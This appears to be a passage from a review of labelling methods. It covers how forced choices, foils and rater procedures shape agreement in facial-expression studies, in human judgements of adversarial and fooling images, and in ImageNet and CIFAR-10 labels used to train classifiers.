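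The second experiment did more than offer options, so the difference between 24 and 80 per cent does not isolate their effect. It also supplied a story and an emotion word, and it asked participants to choose a face that fit, whereas the first experiment showed them a face and asked for a word. Participants could even pick the right face without thinking about emotion, for instance by choosing wide eyes for someone in a story who needs to look at something carefully.

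### What the correction for guessing removes

Some of the gap is simple arithmetic, because a person who guesses between two faces is right half the time, while a person who guesses at a free label is almost never right. Suppose a share s of raters know the answer and the rest guess evenly among k options. The share of correct answers, p, is then s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the standard correction:

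s = (p − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

When people choose between two faces and 80 per cent of their answers are correct, the score corrected for guessing is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60 per cent. With the closest foils, this correction lowers the Hadza score from 64 to 28 per cent and the American score from 87 to 74 per cent.

Gendron and colleagues applied the correction to people who had done both tasks and still found less agreement in the free answers. Judging by the group figures, easy foils seem to explain much of the remaining gap. In the trials with the closest foils, which used only anger, fear and disgust as targets, corrected agreement was 28 per cent among the Hadza and 74 per cent among the Americans. Free labelling of the same three emotions was not far below, averaging 25 and 68 per cent. The comparison is rough because the photographs and some of the participants differed.

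Although the averages were similar, the results also differed widely between emotions. For anger, the Hadza scored 67 per cent with free answers and about 22 per cent on the corrected choice. For fear, they scored 7 per cent with free answers and about 44 per cent on the corrected choice. The two methods evidently differed in more than the amount of guesswork involved.

The formula assumes that raters who don't know the answer guess blindly among all the options, but they can often eliminate some. Suppose the list has six emotions and a rater can rule out four but has no idea which of the other two is right. Half of this rater's answers will be correct, and the formula turns 50 per cent into (0.50 − 0.167) ÷ 0.833, or 40 per cent. This implies that the rater knew the emotion in two faces out of five, although they were guessing between two options every time.

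Elimination can help even more when there are only two faces. Someone who can tell only pleasant from unpleasant will always match a happy story to a smile if the foil is a scowl, so both the raw and the corrected scores are 100 per cent. The same person would have to guess between a scowl and a gasp, because both are unpleasant. If every foil was easy, no formula can separate this ability from recognising specific emotions, so the researcher has to choose foils that distinguish the two.

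Raters can also eliminate options by remembering earlier answers. Once they have used "happy", "sad" and "angry" for other faces, they may give an unfamiliar face whichever label is left. Such methods can make even novel emotion categories and contrived vocalisations look universal, according to work that Gendron and colleagues cite.

### The costs of free answers

Before anyone can calculate agreement between free answers, a coder has to sort them, deciding, for example, whether "furious", "annoyed" and "upset" are one answer or three. Raters who choose from a list do this sorting themselves when they fit their impressions to the categories.

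The Hadza results show how much this can matter. Gendron and colleagues grouped synonyms using clusters of emotion words derived from American participants. About 17 per cent of the Hadza called the scowling face "upset", which was not counted as anger. Counting it could have raised agreement on the scowl from 67 per cent to as much as 83 per cent. A more generous coder might also have counted "laughing" as happiness. Gendron and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that people who say "smiling" or "looking" are inferring a particular emotion. Two coders applying their scheme agreed closely, which shows that the scheme was clear but not that it grouped Hadzane words correctly.

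The evidence on Ekman's side has the same weakness. Ekman acknowledges that neither Izard nor Boucher and Carlson said much about how they sorted people's words into categories. Their agreement figures, like the low Hadza ones, depend partly on the researchers' sorting decisions.

Differences in vocabulary also make free answers hard to interpret. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadzane dictionary, whereas English has hundreds of words for emotions alone. For the stories in the second experiment, the team had to borrow Swahili words for "surprise" and "sadness". The low scores for those two emotions in the first experiment could therefore mean that participants saw something else, or that they lacked a ready word for what they saw. Participants may have used "anger" often because it is one of the few emotion words that come easily, or because Hadza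 people express anger with many different faces. The problem is presumably smaller among raters who share a language, but they may still use different words, such as "irritated" and "angry", for the same expression.

Scoring every answer as either right or wrong also discards information, whichever method produced the answer. LaPalme, Barsade and colleagues (2023), in *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)*, argue that a person who calls a disgusted face angry has perceived more than one who calls it amused, because disgust and anger share many features. Their test of emotion perception allows for degrees of correctness. Training data could keep this information by recording which labels raters confuse.

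Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, raise a doubt that applies whether raters choose from a list or answer in their own words. People who agree to call a face "angry" may be inferring what the person feels, or they may just be using a practical name for a facial display, perhaps one that helps predict what the person will do. Their agreement on the word can't show which they are doing, just as people can agree that a cloud looks "threatening" without thinking it has intentions.

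They add that the usual face databases validate pictures by verbal consensus. If most people call a photograph angry, it counts as an anger photograph, and researchers then use it to study how people perceive anger. They say there is little evidence that such faces predict how the person will behave, and they would prefer researchers to study other responses to faces, including behaviour. Their argument doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but it does mean that a classifier trained on them learns what people call a face, which may be a poor guide to how the person feels.

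### From faces to training data

*AffectNet+* (Fard, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that most datasets for training facial-expression classifiers kept to the short list, with six basic emotions plus "neutral", and that some add contempt. Other datasets expanded the list by combining emotions. RAF-DB has six basic labels and twelve compound ones, such as "happily surprised", and EmotioNet has 23 categories, 14 of them pairs. FER+ relabelled an earlier collection, FER-2013, with eight expressions, alone or combined. These lists let raters record a mixture, but the designers still chose the options in advance.

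AffectNet, one of the largest such datasets, contains about a million images from the web. Human raters labelled some 450,000 of them, with one rater per image, so the dataset cannot show what share of people would have chosen each label. A single rater's label also should not be treated as settled, since Fard and colleagues put the usual agreement between raters on such images below 68 per cent. About 30 per cent of the images in the public training set are labelled "Other" rather than "neutral" or one of the seven emotions. A classifier that has to choose among those eight classes will still assign one of them to any such face.

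AffectNet+ adds soft labels to these images, using scores from classifiers rather than the share of raters who chose each emotion. Fard and colleagues thought that training people to give graded labels would cost too much. They began with about 35,000 training images that at least two people had labelled. For each of the eight classes, they trained networks to separate images with that label from the rest, along with a network that also learned the facial muscle movements associated with each emotion. They then averaged the results, weighted by the classifiers' accuracy. The eight scores are independent, so a face can score highly for both fear and surprise.

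This resembles asking eight yes-or-no questions, one for each emotion, but the training examples came from raters choosing a label from a list. An image they labelled "fear" could serve as a negative example for surprise, even if they would have said yes to both. The scores can recover some of the overlap, because similar faces received different labels, but they are predictions based on list answers and don't show how people would have answered eight separate questions.

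Fard and colleagues also used the scores to sort images by difficulty. An image counted as easy if its highest score matched the original human label. About 68 per cent of the training images were easy by this measure, including 86 per cent of those labelled happiness and 13 per cent of those labelled contempt. For each level of difficulty, they trained a separate classifier on the original labels and tested it on other images of the same level. The classifier for easy images was right 86 per cent of the time, and the one for the most difficult images was right 34 per cent of the time. Some of that difference comes from the sorting, because the easy images were those where another classifier had already agreed with the human label. A low score may mean that the face is ambiguous, or that the lone rater or the classifiers made a mistake.

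To check whether people find soft labels more accurate, the researchers asked six students to compare them with the original labels on a set of 4,000 images. The students could also answer "both" or "none". On average, they preferred the soft label 65 per cent of the time and the single label 22 per cent. In a separate test, they correctly distinguished an image's own soft label from a randomly selected one 81 per cent of the time. The sample was very small, and all six students had attended a training session on universal expressions and then matched at least 75 per cent of the dataset's labels on 40 images, so people who think in other categories might not have qualified. The students may also have preferred soft labels simply because eight scores convey more than one word. They never judged a description in another person's own words, so the tests don't show how free labels would compare.

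AffectNet+ can't show whether free answers would produce a different classifier either, because both of its kinds of label use the same eight classes. To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign raters to label the same photographs either from a list or in their own words, then train the same network on each set of answers. They would need to group the free answers in more than one way, to see whether any difference came from the raters or from the person who grouped their answers. They would also need test images with both kinds of label, because a test set labelled only from the list would favour the classifier trained on list labels.

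## Can the choice of wrong options create agreement between people and machines?

In the studies of faces, the researchers decided in advance which emotion counted as correct. The same method can compare people with an image classifier if the researcher counts the classifier's label as correct and uses other labels as the wrong options. The measured agreement then depends heavily on which wrong options the researcher picks.

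Psychologists have debated this question using "fooling images", patterns of lines, blobs or coloured static that a program changes step by step until a classifier confidently assigns them to a familiar category. A classifier labelled one round golden blob "bagel". Anh Nguyen and his colleagues published the best-known set in 2015 and called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had not tested that on people.

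### Forty-eight images and forty-eight labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people would choose the same labels as the classifier AlexNet for 48 of Nguyen's images. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. In the first experiment, people saw each image with two labels and guessed which one was the machine's. The other label was chosen at random from those of the other 47 images. In the second experiment, the other label was the machine's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. In the third, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, while another answered the question "What is this?" but still had to pick from the 48 labels rather than answer freely.

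Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Options | People counted as agreeing | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
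| Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |

Both columns are correct, but they differ because of how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images should match the machine about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. In the "What is this?" group, that came to 156 of 174 people. This method counted a person who matched the machine on 2 of the 48 images the same as someone who matched it on all 48.

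Dujmović and colleagues calculated how people would score if they chose labels at random. About 26 per cent would match the machine on two or more images, and 37 per cent would match it on exactly one. Adding half of the second group to the first gives 45 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is far above that, so people were clearly not choosing at random. But none of the 335 people who saw all 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

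The drop in mean agreement from 74 to 10 per cent can also be misleading. Under Luce's rule, a label nearly three times as strong as each of its rivals gets 74 per cent of choices against one rival and only 6 per cent against 47. When people chose from the long list, mean agreement was somewhat higher than that, probably because a few labels fitted their images very well. Dujmović and colleagues point out that one of the images looks like a chain-link fence.

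In the "What is this?" group, though, another label was more popular than the machine's for 79 per cent of the images, and the machine's label ranked tenth on average. Zhou and Firestone had used a looser measure, counting how often the machine's label was among the five most popular. Among people guessing the machine's answer, it was for 63 per cent of the images, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. So the machine's label often seemed plausible to people even when it wasn't their first choice.

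### Random and competitive foils

If people were choosing labels that seemed plausible, they should agree with the classifier less often when the foils seem equally plausible. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 images and four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw competitive foils, which shared visible features with the image. For example, the foils for an image with a bright orange curve, which the classifier had labelled "volcano", were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Another 100 people saw foils drawn at random from the original 48 labels.

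People chose the machine's label 49.8 per cent of the time with random foils and 28.5 per cent of the time with competitive foils. Guessing would give 25 per cent in both conditions, so a correction for guessing can't explain the difference. People choose "volcano" over "penguin" and "computer keyboard", for example, because it is the only label that suggests something orange, but that clue doesn't help them choose between "volcano" and "table lamp".

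The classifier had given its label more than 99 per cent probability with 999 other labels available, including the competitive ones. People either could not see what the classifier had used to choose "volcano" over the other labels, or did not treat it as a sign of a volcano.

Zhou and Firestone foresaw part of this problem, so they used the machine's second choice as the foil, or wrong option. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a classifier gives one label more than 99 per cent of its confidence, its second choice may not be hard for a person to reject. But they chose their own competitive foils by judging which labels shared features with the image, and a determined researcher could presumably find foils that people would choose over almost any label.

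A later experiment in the same article relied less on the researchers' judgement. It used 20 images to which at least nine out of ten classifiers gave the same label. Twenty people first gave three labels for each image in their own words, which guided the researchers' choice of foils. Agreement with the machines then fell below 25 per cent. People were actively choosing other labels, not just failing to recognise the machines' category.

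This is a hard test because the foils resemble what people would have said. It fairly tests whether people and classifiers rank the same label first, but it would miss a weaker resemblance that both detect. Random foils can reveal a weak resemblance, but a high score with random foils doesn't show that anybody would choose the machine's label over other reasonable ones.

The choice of images also affects agreement. For each of ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five fooling images looked most like a member of the category and which looked least like one. New participants then labelled either the most similar or the least similar images, with wrong options chosen at random in both cases. Their agreement with the classifier was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar. The classifier was equally confident about both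 sets, so its confidence did not predict which images people would label as it did.

Foils can turn a faint visible clue into a high score, but forcing people to choose does not create agreement without some clue in the images. In another experiment, 200 people saw three images of coloured static and were asked to pick the one that contained, for example, a robin. They performed at chance overall and did not reliably beat chance on any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found 29 per cent agreement on a similar task with eight other static images, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. They noted that, on very close inspection, those images often have a small "object" near the centre.

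### Firestone's reply

Chaz Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' critique for *eLife*, which published his comments under his name alongside the article. He replied that he and Zhou had set out to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and that even the lower averages refuted it. According to Firestone, Nguyen himself had since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

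He defended counting with an analogy. Suppose someone says a diet is totally ineffective. A researcher could measure the average weight loss or count how many people lost any weight. If 95 per cent of dieters lost weight, the diet can hardly be useless, even if most of them lost very little. The average can also mislead, because a few people who lose a lot of weight can hide a majority who gain it. The final version of the critique accepts counting as a reasonable way to test whether agreement is above chance, but not to measure how much agreement there is.

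Firestone is right about the narrow claim, but his analogy deals with the counting and not with the foils. The weight a dieter loses doesn't depend on which other diets were on offer, whereas agreement with the machine fell by 21 percentage points when only the foils changed.

The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone had already written that people probably did not recognise most of the images, and would be unlikely to identify the categories without some idea of the options. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Classifiers cannot express this difference, because they too must choose from a fixed list. On this view, the people and the machine both chose the best available match, and neither answer shows that the image looked to be a bagel.

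### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Researchers can also ask about resemblance directly, an approach that grew out of experiments on ordinary photographs with pixels changed slightly to make classifiers mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) flashed such photographs for about 63 milliseconds and asked 38 people to choose between two labels. In some trials both labels were wrong. People might see an aeroplane, altered so that classifiers would call it a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". More than half the time, they chose the label that the alteration favoured.

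When the right label was available, people made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with controls, to which the researchers added the alteration upside down. The controls had almost the same amount and kind of noise, but the noise no longer lined up with the picture. Classifiers rarely mislabelled the controls.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, a team that included most of the earlier researchers, identified a weakness in this kind of label choice. If a person must answer "cat" or "dog", the answer doesn't show whether the altered dog looked like a cat, like some third animal, or just like a bad picture of a dog.

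They therefore switched to item choice. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and picked the one that looked more like a cat, or a member of some other category. Each pixel differed from the original by at most 2 to 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Both versions showed the same thing, so the subject of the photograph couldn't decide the answer. The next table uses cats and trucks as the example. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bias, in percentage points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

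| Original photograph | The two versions | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | One altered to seem more cat-like to classifiers, one to seem less so | 3 to 5 |
| Not a cat | One altered towards "cat", one with the same alteration mirrored | 5 to 7 |
| Neither a cat nor a truck | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

Each experiment had between 389 and 396 participants. The first result could have another explanation, because an alteration might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. The second experiment partly controls for this by using a mirrored version with the same amount of alteration. The correctly aligned alterations still made pictures look more distorted than the mirrored ones did, but a follow-up found that people weren't basing their choices on the distortion.

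The third experiment best addresses the worry about hidden third categories. For the same pair of pictures, people were sometimes asked which version was more cat-like and sometimes which was more truck-like. Someone who always chose the sharper picture, or the more distorted one, would pick the same version both times, agreeing with the classifiers on one question and disagreeing on the other, for an average of 50 per cent. People agreed with the classifiers more than 50 per cent of the time, so their choices must have depended on the category in the question.

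It doesn't follow that the altered picture looked like a cat. The truck alteration could have made its version less cat-like, so people might have chosen the other picture even if it looked no more like a cat than before. The experiment with mirrored controls makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues also acknowledge that the question can sound nonsensical, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more cat-like, and that people may have understood it in different ways.

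### Why a small bias need not produce the label

The biases are reliable but small. With the smallest alterations, people in the third experiment chose the classifier-favoured version 52 per cent of the time. A classifier not used to create the alterations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. When people labelled single altered pictures, they made relatively few mistakes even with the strongest of these alterations, so the pictures did not plainly look like cats to them.

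A simple model shows how people can favour the altered picture when asked which is more like a cat, yet never call it a cat unprompted. Suppose the impression of "cat-ness" a picture gives varies from look to look, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the control and 0.2 for the altered version. A rater who picks the stronger impression will choose the altered version about 56 per cent of the time, six points above chance and much as people did in these experiments. Now suppose that nobody says "cat" unprompted unless the impression exceeds 5. The altered version would pass that threshold less than once in a million looks. The threshold is invented, but any high threshold has the same effect.

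Collecting more answers makes the bias easier to detect but not larger. It can look much larger, though, if a developer keeps only the majority choice for each pair. If every rater independently chose the altered version 56 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 raters would choose it in about 89 per cent of pairs, and a majority of 1,001 almost always would. A model trained on those majorities would be learning from labels that agree almost perfectly with the classifiers, although each rater's answer was close to a coin toss. Storing the share of raters who chose each version, 0.56 and 0.44, would avoid this.

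*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often failed to classify altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and concludes that classifiers are closer to human performance than researchers had thought. But failing on the same pictures is weaker evidence of similarity than making the same mistake, because a person who can no longer recognise a dog doesn't necessarily see the cat that the classifier reports.

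### When both labels come from machines

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing foils by hand. The researchers took classifiers trained to resist the small pixel changes described above and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The researchers compared the classifiers on the same two labels, ignoring the other 998, so that people and machines had the same options.

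The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed or where people said they were certain.

The two classifiers compared on each picture always disagree about it, so every human choice matches one and misses the other, and the average score across the four has to be 50 per cent. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest. The design could have shown a clear winner, because in a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent.

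Seventeen other classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, give a better idea of general agreement. On average, they matched an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Two classifiers agreed 67.2 per cent of the time, so classifiers differed from people about as much as from one another. These figures apply to pictures chosen to provoke disagreement, and agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

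The labels may also partly explain why people agree with each other, since people can rule out "race car" without recognising a lion. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses this by adding a "Cannot tell" button to a list of ten labels. Reznik and colleagues let people mark an answer as a guess, but still made them choose one of the two labels.

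## What did ImageNet's yes-or-no question teach image classifiers?

AlexNet, the classifier in the fooling-image experiments, learned its categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The people in those experiments chose between labels, whereas ImageNet's raters checked one label at a time, without knowing what the other 999 were.

### How ImageNet got its labels

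*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures got their labels. ImageNet's creators first picked classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. They then entered each class's synonyms into several image search engines, in several languages. Sometimes they added a word for the broader category, so the searches for "whippet" included "whippet dog". Every picture that came back from the search for "whippet" had "whippet" as its proposed label, and later steps could only keep the picture with that label or remove it from the collection.

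Raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked the proposed labels. They saw a description of one class, links to Wikipedia and a grid of pictures, and ticked every picture that contained an object of that class. Their instructions were to ignore clutter. Several people saw each grid, and a picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority ticked it.

Each tick answers a question about one label, so a rater who ticks "whippet" hasn't ruled out "greyhound", or the sofa the dog is lying on. But classifiers usually use softmax, which makes the probabilities of all the labels add up to one, so training in effect treats a yes to one label as a no to the other 999, although no rater had considered those labels.

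A label can also look acceptable only because the rater sees no better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". "Feather boa" and "school bus" are both ImageNet classes, but the raters who checked these labels didn't know that. ImageNet also has 24 breeds of terrier, which few non-experts could tell apart. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, raters would probably have accepted it.

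### Asking about one label, then about several

To find out how often this happened, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which developers use for testing, with ten pictures per class. For each picture, they collected the five most probable labels from each of ten classifiers and added the official label, which gave about 14 labels per picture. Raters checked each label separately, on grids like the original ones, with nine people per grid. A label's selection frequency for a picture is the share of raters who tick it.

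Raters selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, and at least half as often for more than 70 per cent. Some of these pictures contain two objects, so both labels are right. But raters often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, for pictures that seemed to show only one object.

In a second task, new raters saw one picture with a short list of labels that had done well in the first. They marked every label that applied, using only one label per object, and also named the main object. A rater could mark both "soccer ball" and "Scotch terrier", but had to choose between "Scotch terrier" and "toy terrier". This task covered 6,761 pictures. The researchers had left out pictures where the official label was clearly ahead, as well as 150 where nobody had accepted it.

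Raters selected far fewer labels in this task, partly because of its rules. The researchers counted the labels that at least two raters had given to the main object. If nine raters name one main object each, at most four labels can reach that count, whereas all 14 could in the first task. The drop shows that raters had accepted many labels in the single-label check that they would not have picked over the alternatives, not that anyone recognised the pictures better.

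The second task also showed which object people considered the main one in each picture. Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, or 30 per cent, most raters chose a main object other than the official one. Across all the pictures, the raters' choice matched the official label only about 80 per cent of the time, even though that label was always on the list.

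These figures depend on how Tsipras and colleagues built the list. Even a well-fitting label could not appear unless one of the ten classifiers had proposed it, and most labels needed votes in the first task to reach the second. Near-synonyms that reached the second task would have split the vote, as in the "sled dog" example. The raters weren't experts, so some may have overruled a correct breed name that came from a specialist website. The layout also differed, with a grid of 48 pictures in one task and a single picture in the other. Researchers who work with text have since compared task versions by randomly assigning raters to them, which Tsipras and colleagues did not do.

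### Selection frequency and its bias

Selection frequencies also have a statistical problem, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). They found it while studying why classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built ImageNet-v2 in 2019 as a new test set, following ImageNet's original procedure. They chose new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet pictures, so the two sets should have been about equally easy.

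Engstrom and colleagues explain the cause with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, while coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

A selection frequency from ten raters is a similar short run of flips. Most pictures that come straight from a search fit their label less well than the pictures that had already passed ImageNet's check. If a new picture gets a high score, there is a fair chance that it was lucky with its raters. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues assume that the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After matching with n raters per picture, the new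 set is a mixture:

matched set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the unfiltered distribution

If α and β are both 2, ten raters per picture give a set that is 71 per cent like ImageNet and 29 per cent like the unfiltered search results. With 40 raters, the ImageNet share rises to 91 per cent, but it never reaches 100, however many raters are added.

The real data showed the same pattern. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71 per cent for ImageNet and 73 per cent for the new set. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new raters about each picture, the averages were 85.2 per cent for ImageNet and 80.7 per cent for the new set. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy gap unexplained, so most of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from filtering pictures by a noisy share of ticks.

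The same bias could make the finding of "nearly 40 per cent" too high. ImageNet's official labels had already passed one check, so a low score from new raters is more likely to be bad luck for an official label than for a rival label. Ties also raise the figure, because a rival only had to equal the official label among nine raters, and each picture had about 13 rivals. Tsipras and colleagues tested for the bias by repeating the analysis with five raters instead of nine. Using fewer raters should have made the bias worse, but the results hardly changed. The 650 disagreements about the main object come from the second task, which this bias doesn't affect.

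### What the classifiers learned

When a picture contains several objects, a classifier can name one of them correctly and still be marked wrong. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was more than 10 per cent lower on such pictures. The difference almost disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the picture, so many of the apparent mistakes were correct labels for another object.

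On the 650 pictures where people named a different main object, classifiers also predicted the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, people shown a soldier wearing a pickelhaube, a spiked military helmet, tend to say that the main object is the military uniform. But if the picture came from a search for "pickelhaube", raters had only to confirm that it contained one, so that became its label. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely contain the helmet. Predicting "pickelhaube" whenever both are present then gives the official answer.

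In practice, the classifier has learned to predict which search returned the picture. This improves its score on ImageNet because the test pictures came from the same kind of search. However, its prediction could be wrong for someone who wants software to name the most prominent thing in a photograph.

Beyer and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method. They imagined a classifier that knows every correct label for a picture but not which one is official, so it picks one of them at random. The table compares this classifier's expected accuracy with that of Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, and VGG16, an older one.

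| Official label | Random choice among correct labels | Noisy Student | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 97.6% | 78.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 100.0% | 55.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 93.2% | 70.5% |

More than three quarters of the "desktop computer" pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues conclude that recent classifiers owe much of their progress to exploiting biases in the labelling procedure. The table alone can't establish that, because the official label might name the most prominent object more often than chance, and a classifier that had learned to do the same would beat random choice without exploiting any bias. The 650 pictures are better evidence because people had named something other than the official label as the main object.

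For some pairs of classes, ImageNet's labels gave classifiers almost nothing to learn. ImageNet separates "rifle" from "assault rifle" and "laptop computer" from "notebook computer", though raters checking "laptop" and "notebook" sometimes got the same Wikipedia link for both. For several pairs that raters confused, every classifier that Tsipras and colleagues examined did little better than chance at telling the two classes apart, and even the best ones were less than 40 per cent accurate on them. This is probably because searches for the two names returned much the same pictures and raters accepted them under either name. If so, which of the two official labels a picture has is nearly random, and a classifier can't predict it from the picture.

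Classifiers did well on other pairs of classes that raters confused. The search engines had presumably separated those classes, so the labels contained a distinction that the raters could not see. That distinction might be a real difference between two breeds of dog, or just a difference in the kinds of website the pictures came from. Either way, disagreement among non-expert raters is weak evidence that an official label is wrong.

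### Relabelling with the rivals in view

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set using a task that fell between checking one label and choosing among several. Raters saw one picture with up to eight proposed labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each. They were to answer "yes" or "no" only if they were 95 per cent sure. A rater looking at a feather boa could now compare "quill" with "feather boa", and could also accept two labels if the picture showed two objects.

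The proposed labels came from six classifiers and the official label. The researchers chose the six from 19 by testing them on 256 pictures that experts had labelled, and the six classifiers' proposals covered 97 per cent of the experts' labels. If all the classifiers agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it without a new check, which cut the number of pictures to check from 50,000 to 24,889. Five raters answered each remaining task. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving less weight to people who seemed to make more errors. For animals, it also counted the official label as an extra rater's vote, because ordinary raters often can't identify species.

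The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, known as the ReaL labels. The other 3,163 pictures got no labels. Under ReaL accuracy, a classifier is right if its top prediction is any of a picture's accepted labels. The official ImageNet labels score 90.0 per cent on this measure, and by 2020 two classifiers had already scored higher, at about 90.5 each. Gains in ImageNet accuracy had also begun to come with smaller gains in ReaL accuracy. Each extra point went with about 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

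Classifiers influenced the ReaL labels as well, because raters could accept only what the classifiers or the official list had proposed. ReaL would still omit any object that these sources all missed.

Beyer and colleagues also changed how classifiers learn from the original training labels. They used a method known as sigmoid loss, which trains the classifier to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each of the 1,000 labels instead of making the labels compete for probability. This is closer to what ImageNet's raters did, although every label the raters never checked still counts as a "no". The researchers further improved training by removing the roughly 10 per cent of pictures whose labels a strong classifier disagreed with.

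Together, the two changes raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent with an ordinary amount of training. With ten times as much training, the unchanged version fell to 75.9 per cent, while the changed one reached 78.5. Their ReaL accuracy after the longer training was 81.6 and 84.1 per cent, respectively. Bad labels seem to do more harm the longer a classifier trains on them, perhaps because it has time to memorise them. However, removing labels that don't match a classifier's predictions doesn't show how raters would have answered if they had seen the alternatives.

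### Training on the shares of a ten-way choice

The pictures in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels on each side and fall into ten classes, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked people to sort its 10,000 test pictures by clicking one of the ten labels, whose positions varied between participants. They collected 511,400 choices from 2,571 people, or about 51 per picture, and called the result CIFAR-10H. Unlike ImageNet's raters, these people saw every label at once and had to pick one.

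The researchers kept the shares as soft labels, so training penalised a classifier that gave "cat" 99 per cent when only 60 per cent of the choices were for "cat". They trained eight kinds of classifier on these labels and compared them with the same kinds trained on one correct label per picture. The next table gives averages across the eight. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises it a lot.

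| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

ImageNet-Far contains less familiar members of the ten classes, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer". The gains in accuracy were small but appeared for every classifier. Cross-entropy improved more because the classifiers trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

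Classifiers may not need fifty opinions about every picture. Peterson and colleagues also gave all pictures in a class the same soft label, the average for that class. This average shows that people confuse cats with dogs in general, but not which cats look like dogs. On a separate set of new pictures, the classifier VGG had a cross-entropy, where lower is better, of 0.62 after further training with single labels, 0.51 with class averages and 0.49 with individual soft labels. For DenseNet, the figures were 0.51, 0.42 and 0.40, and for PyramidNet the class averages did slightly better than the individual labels. So most of the benefit on new pictures seems to come from information about which classes people mix up. However, classifiers trained with individual labels were clearly better at predicting how people would divide over a particular picture.

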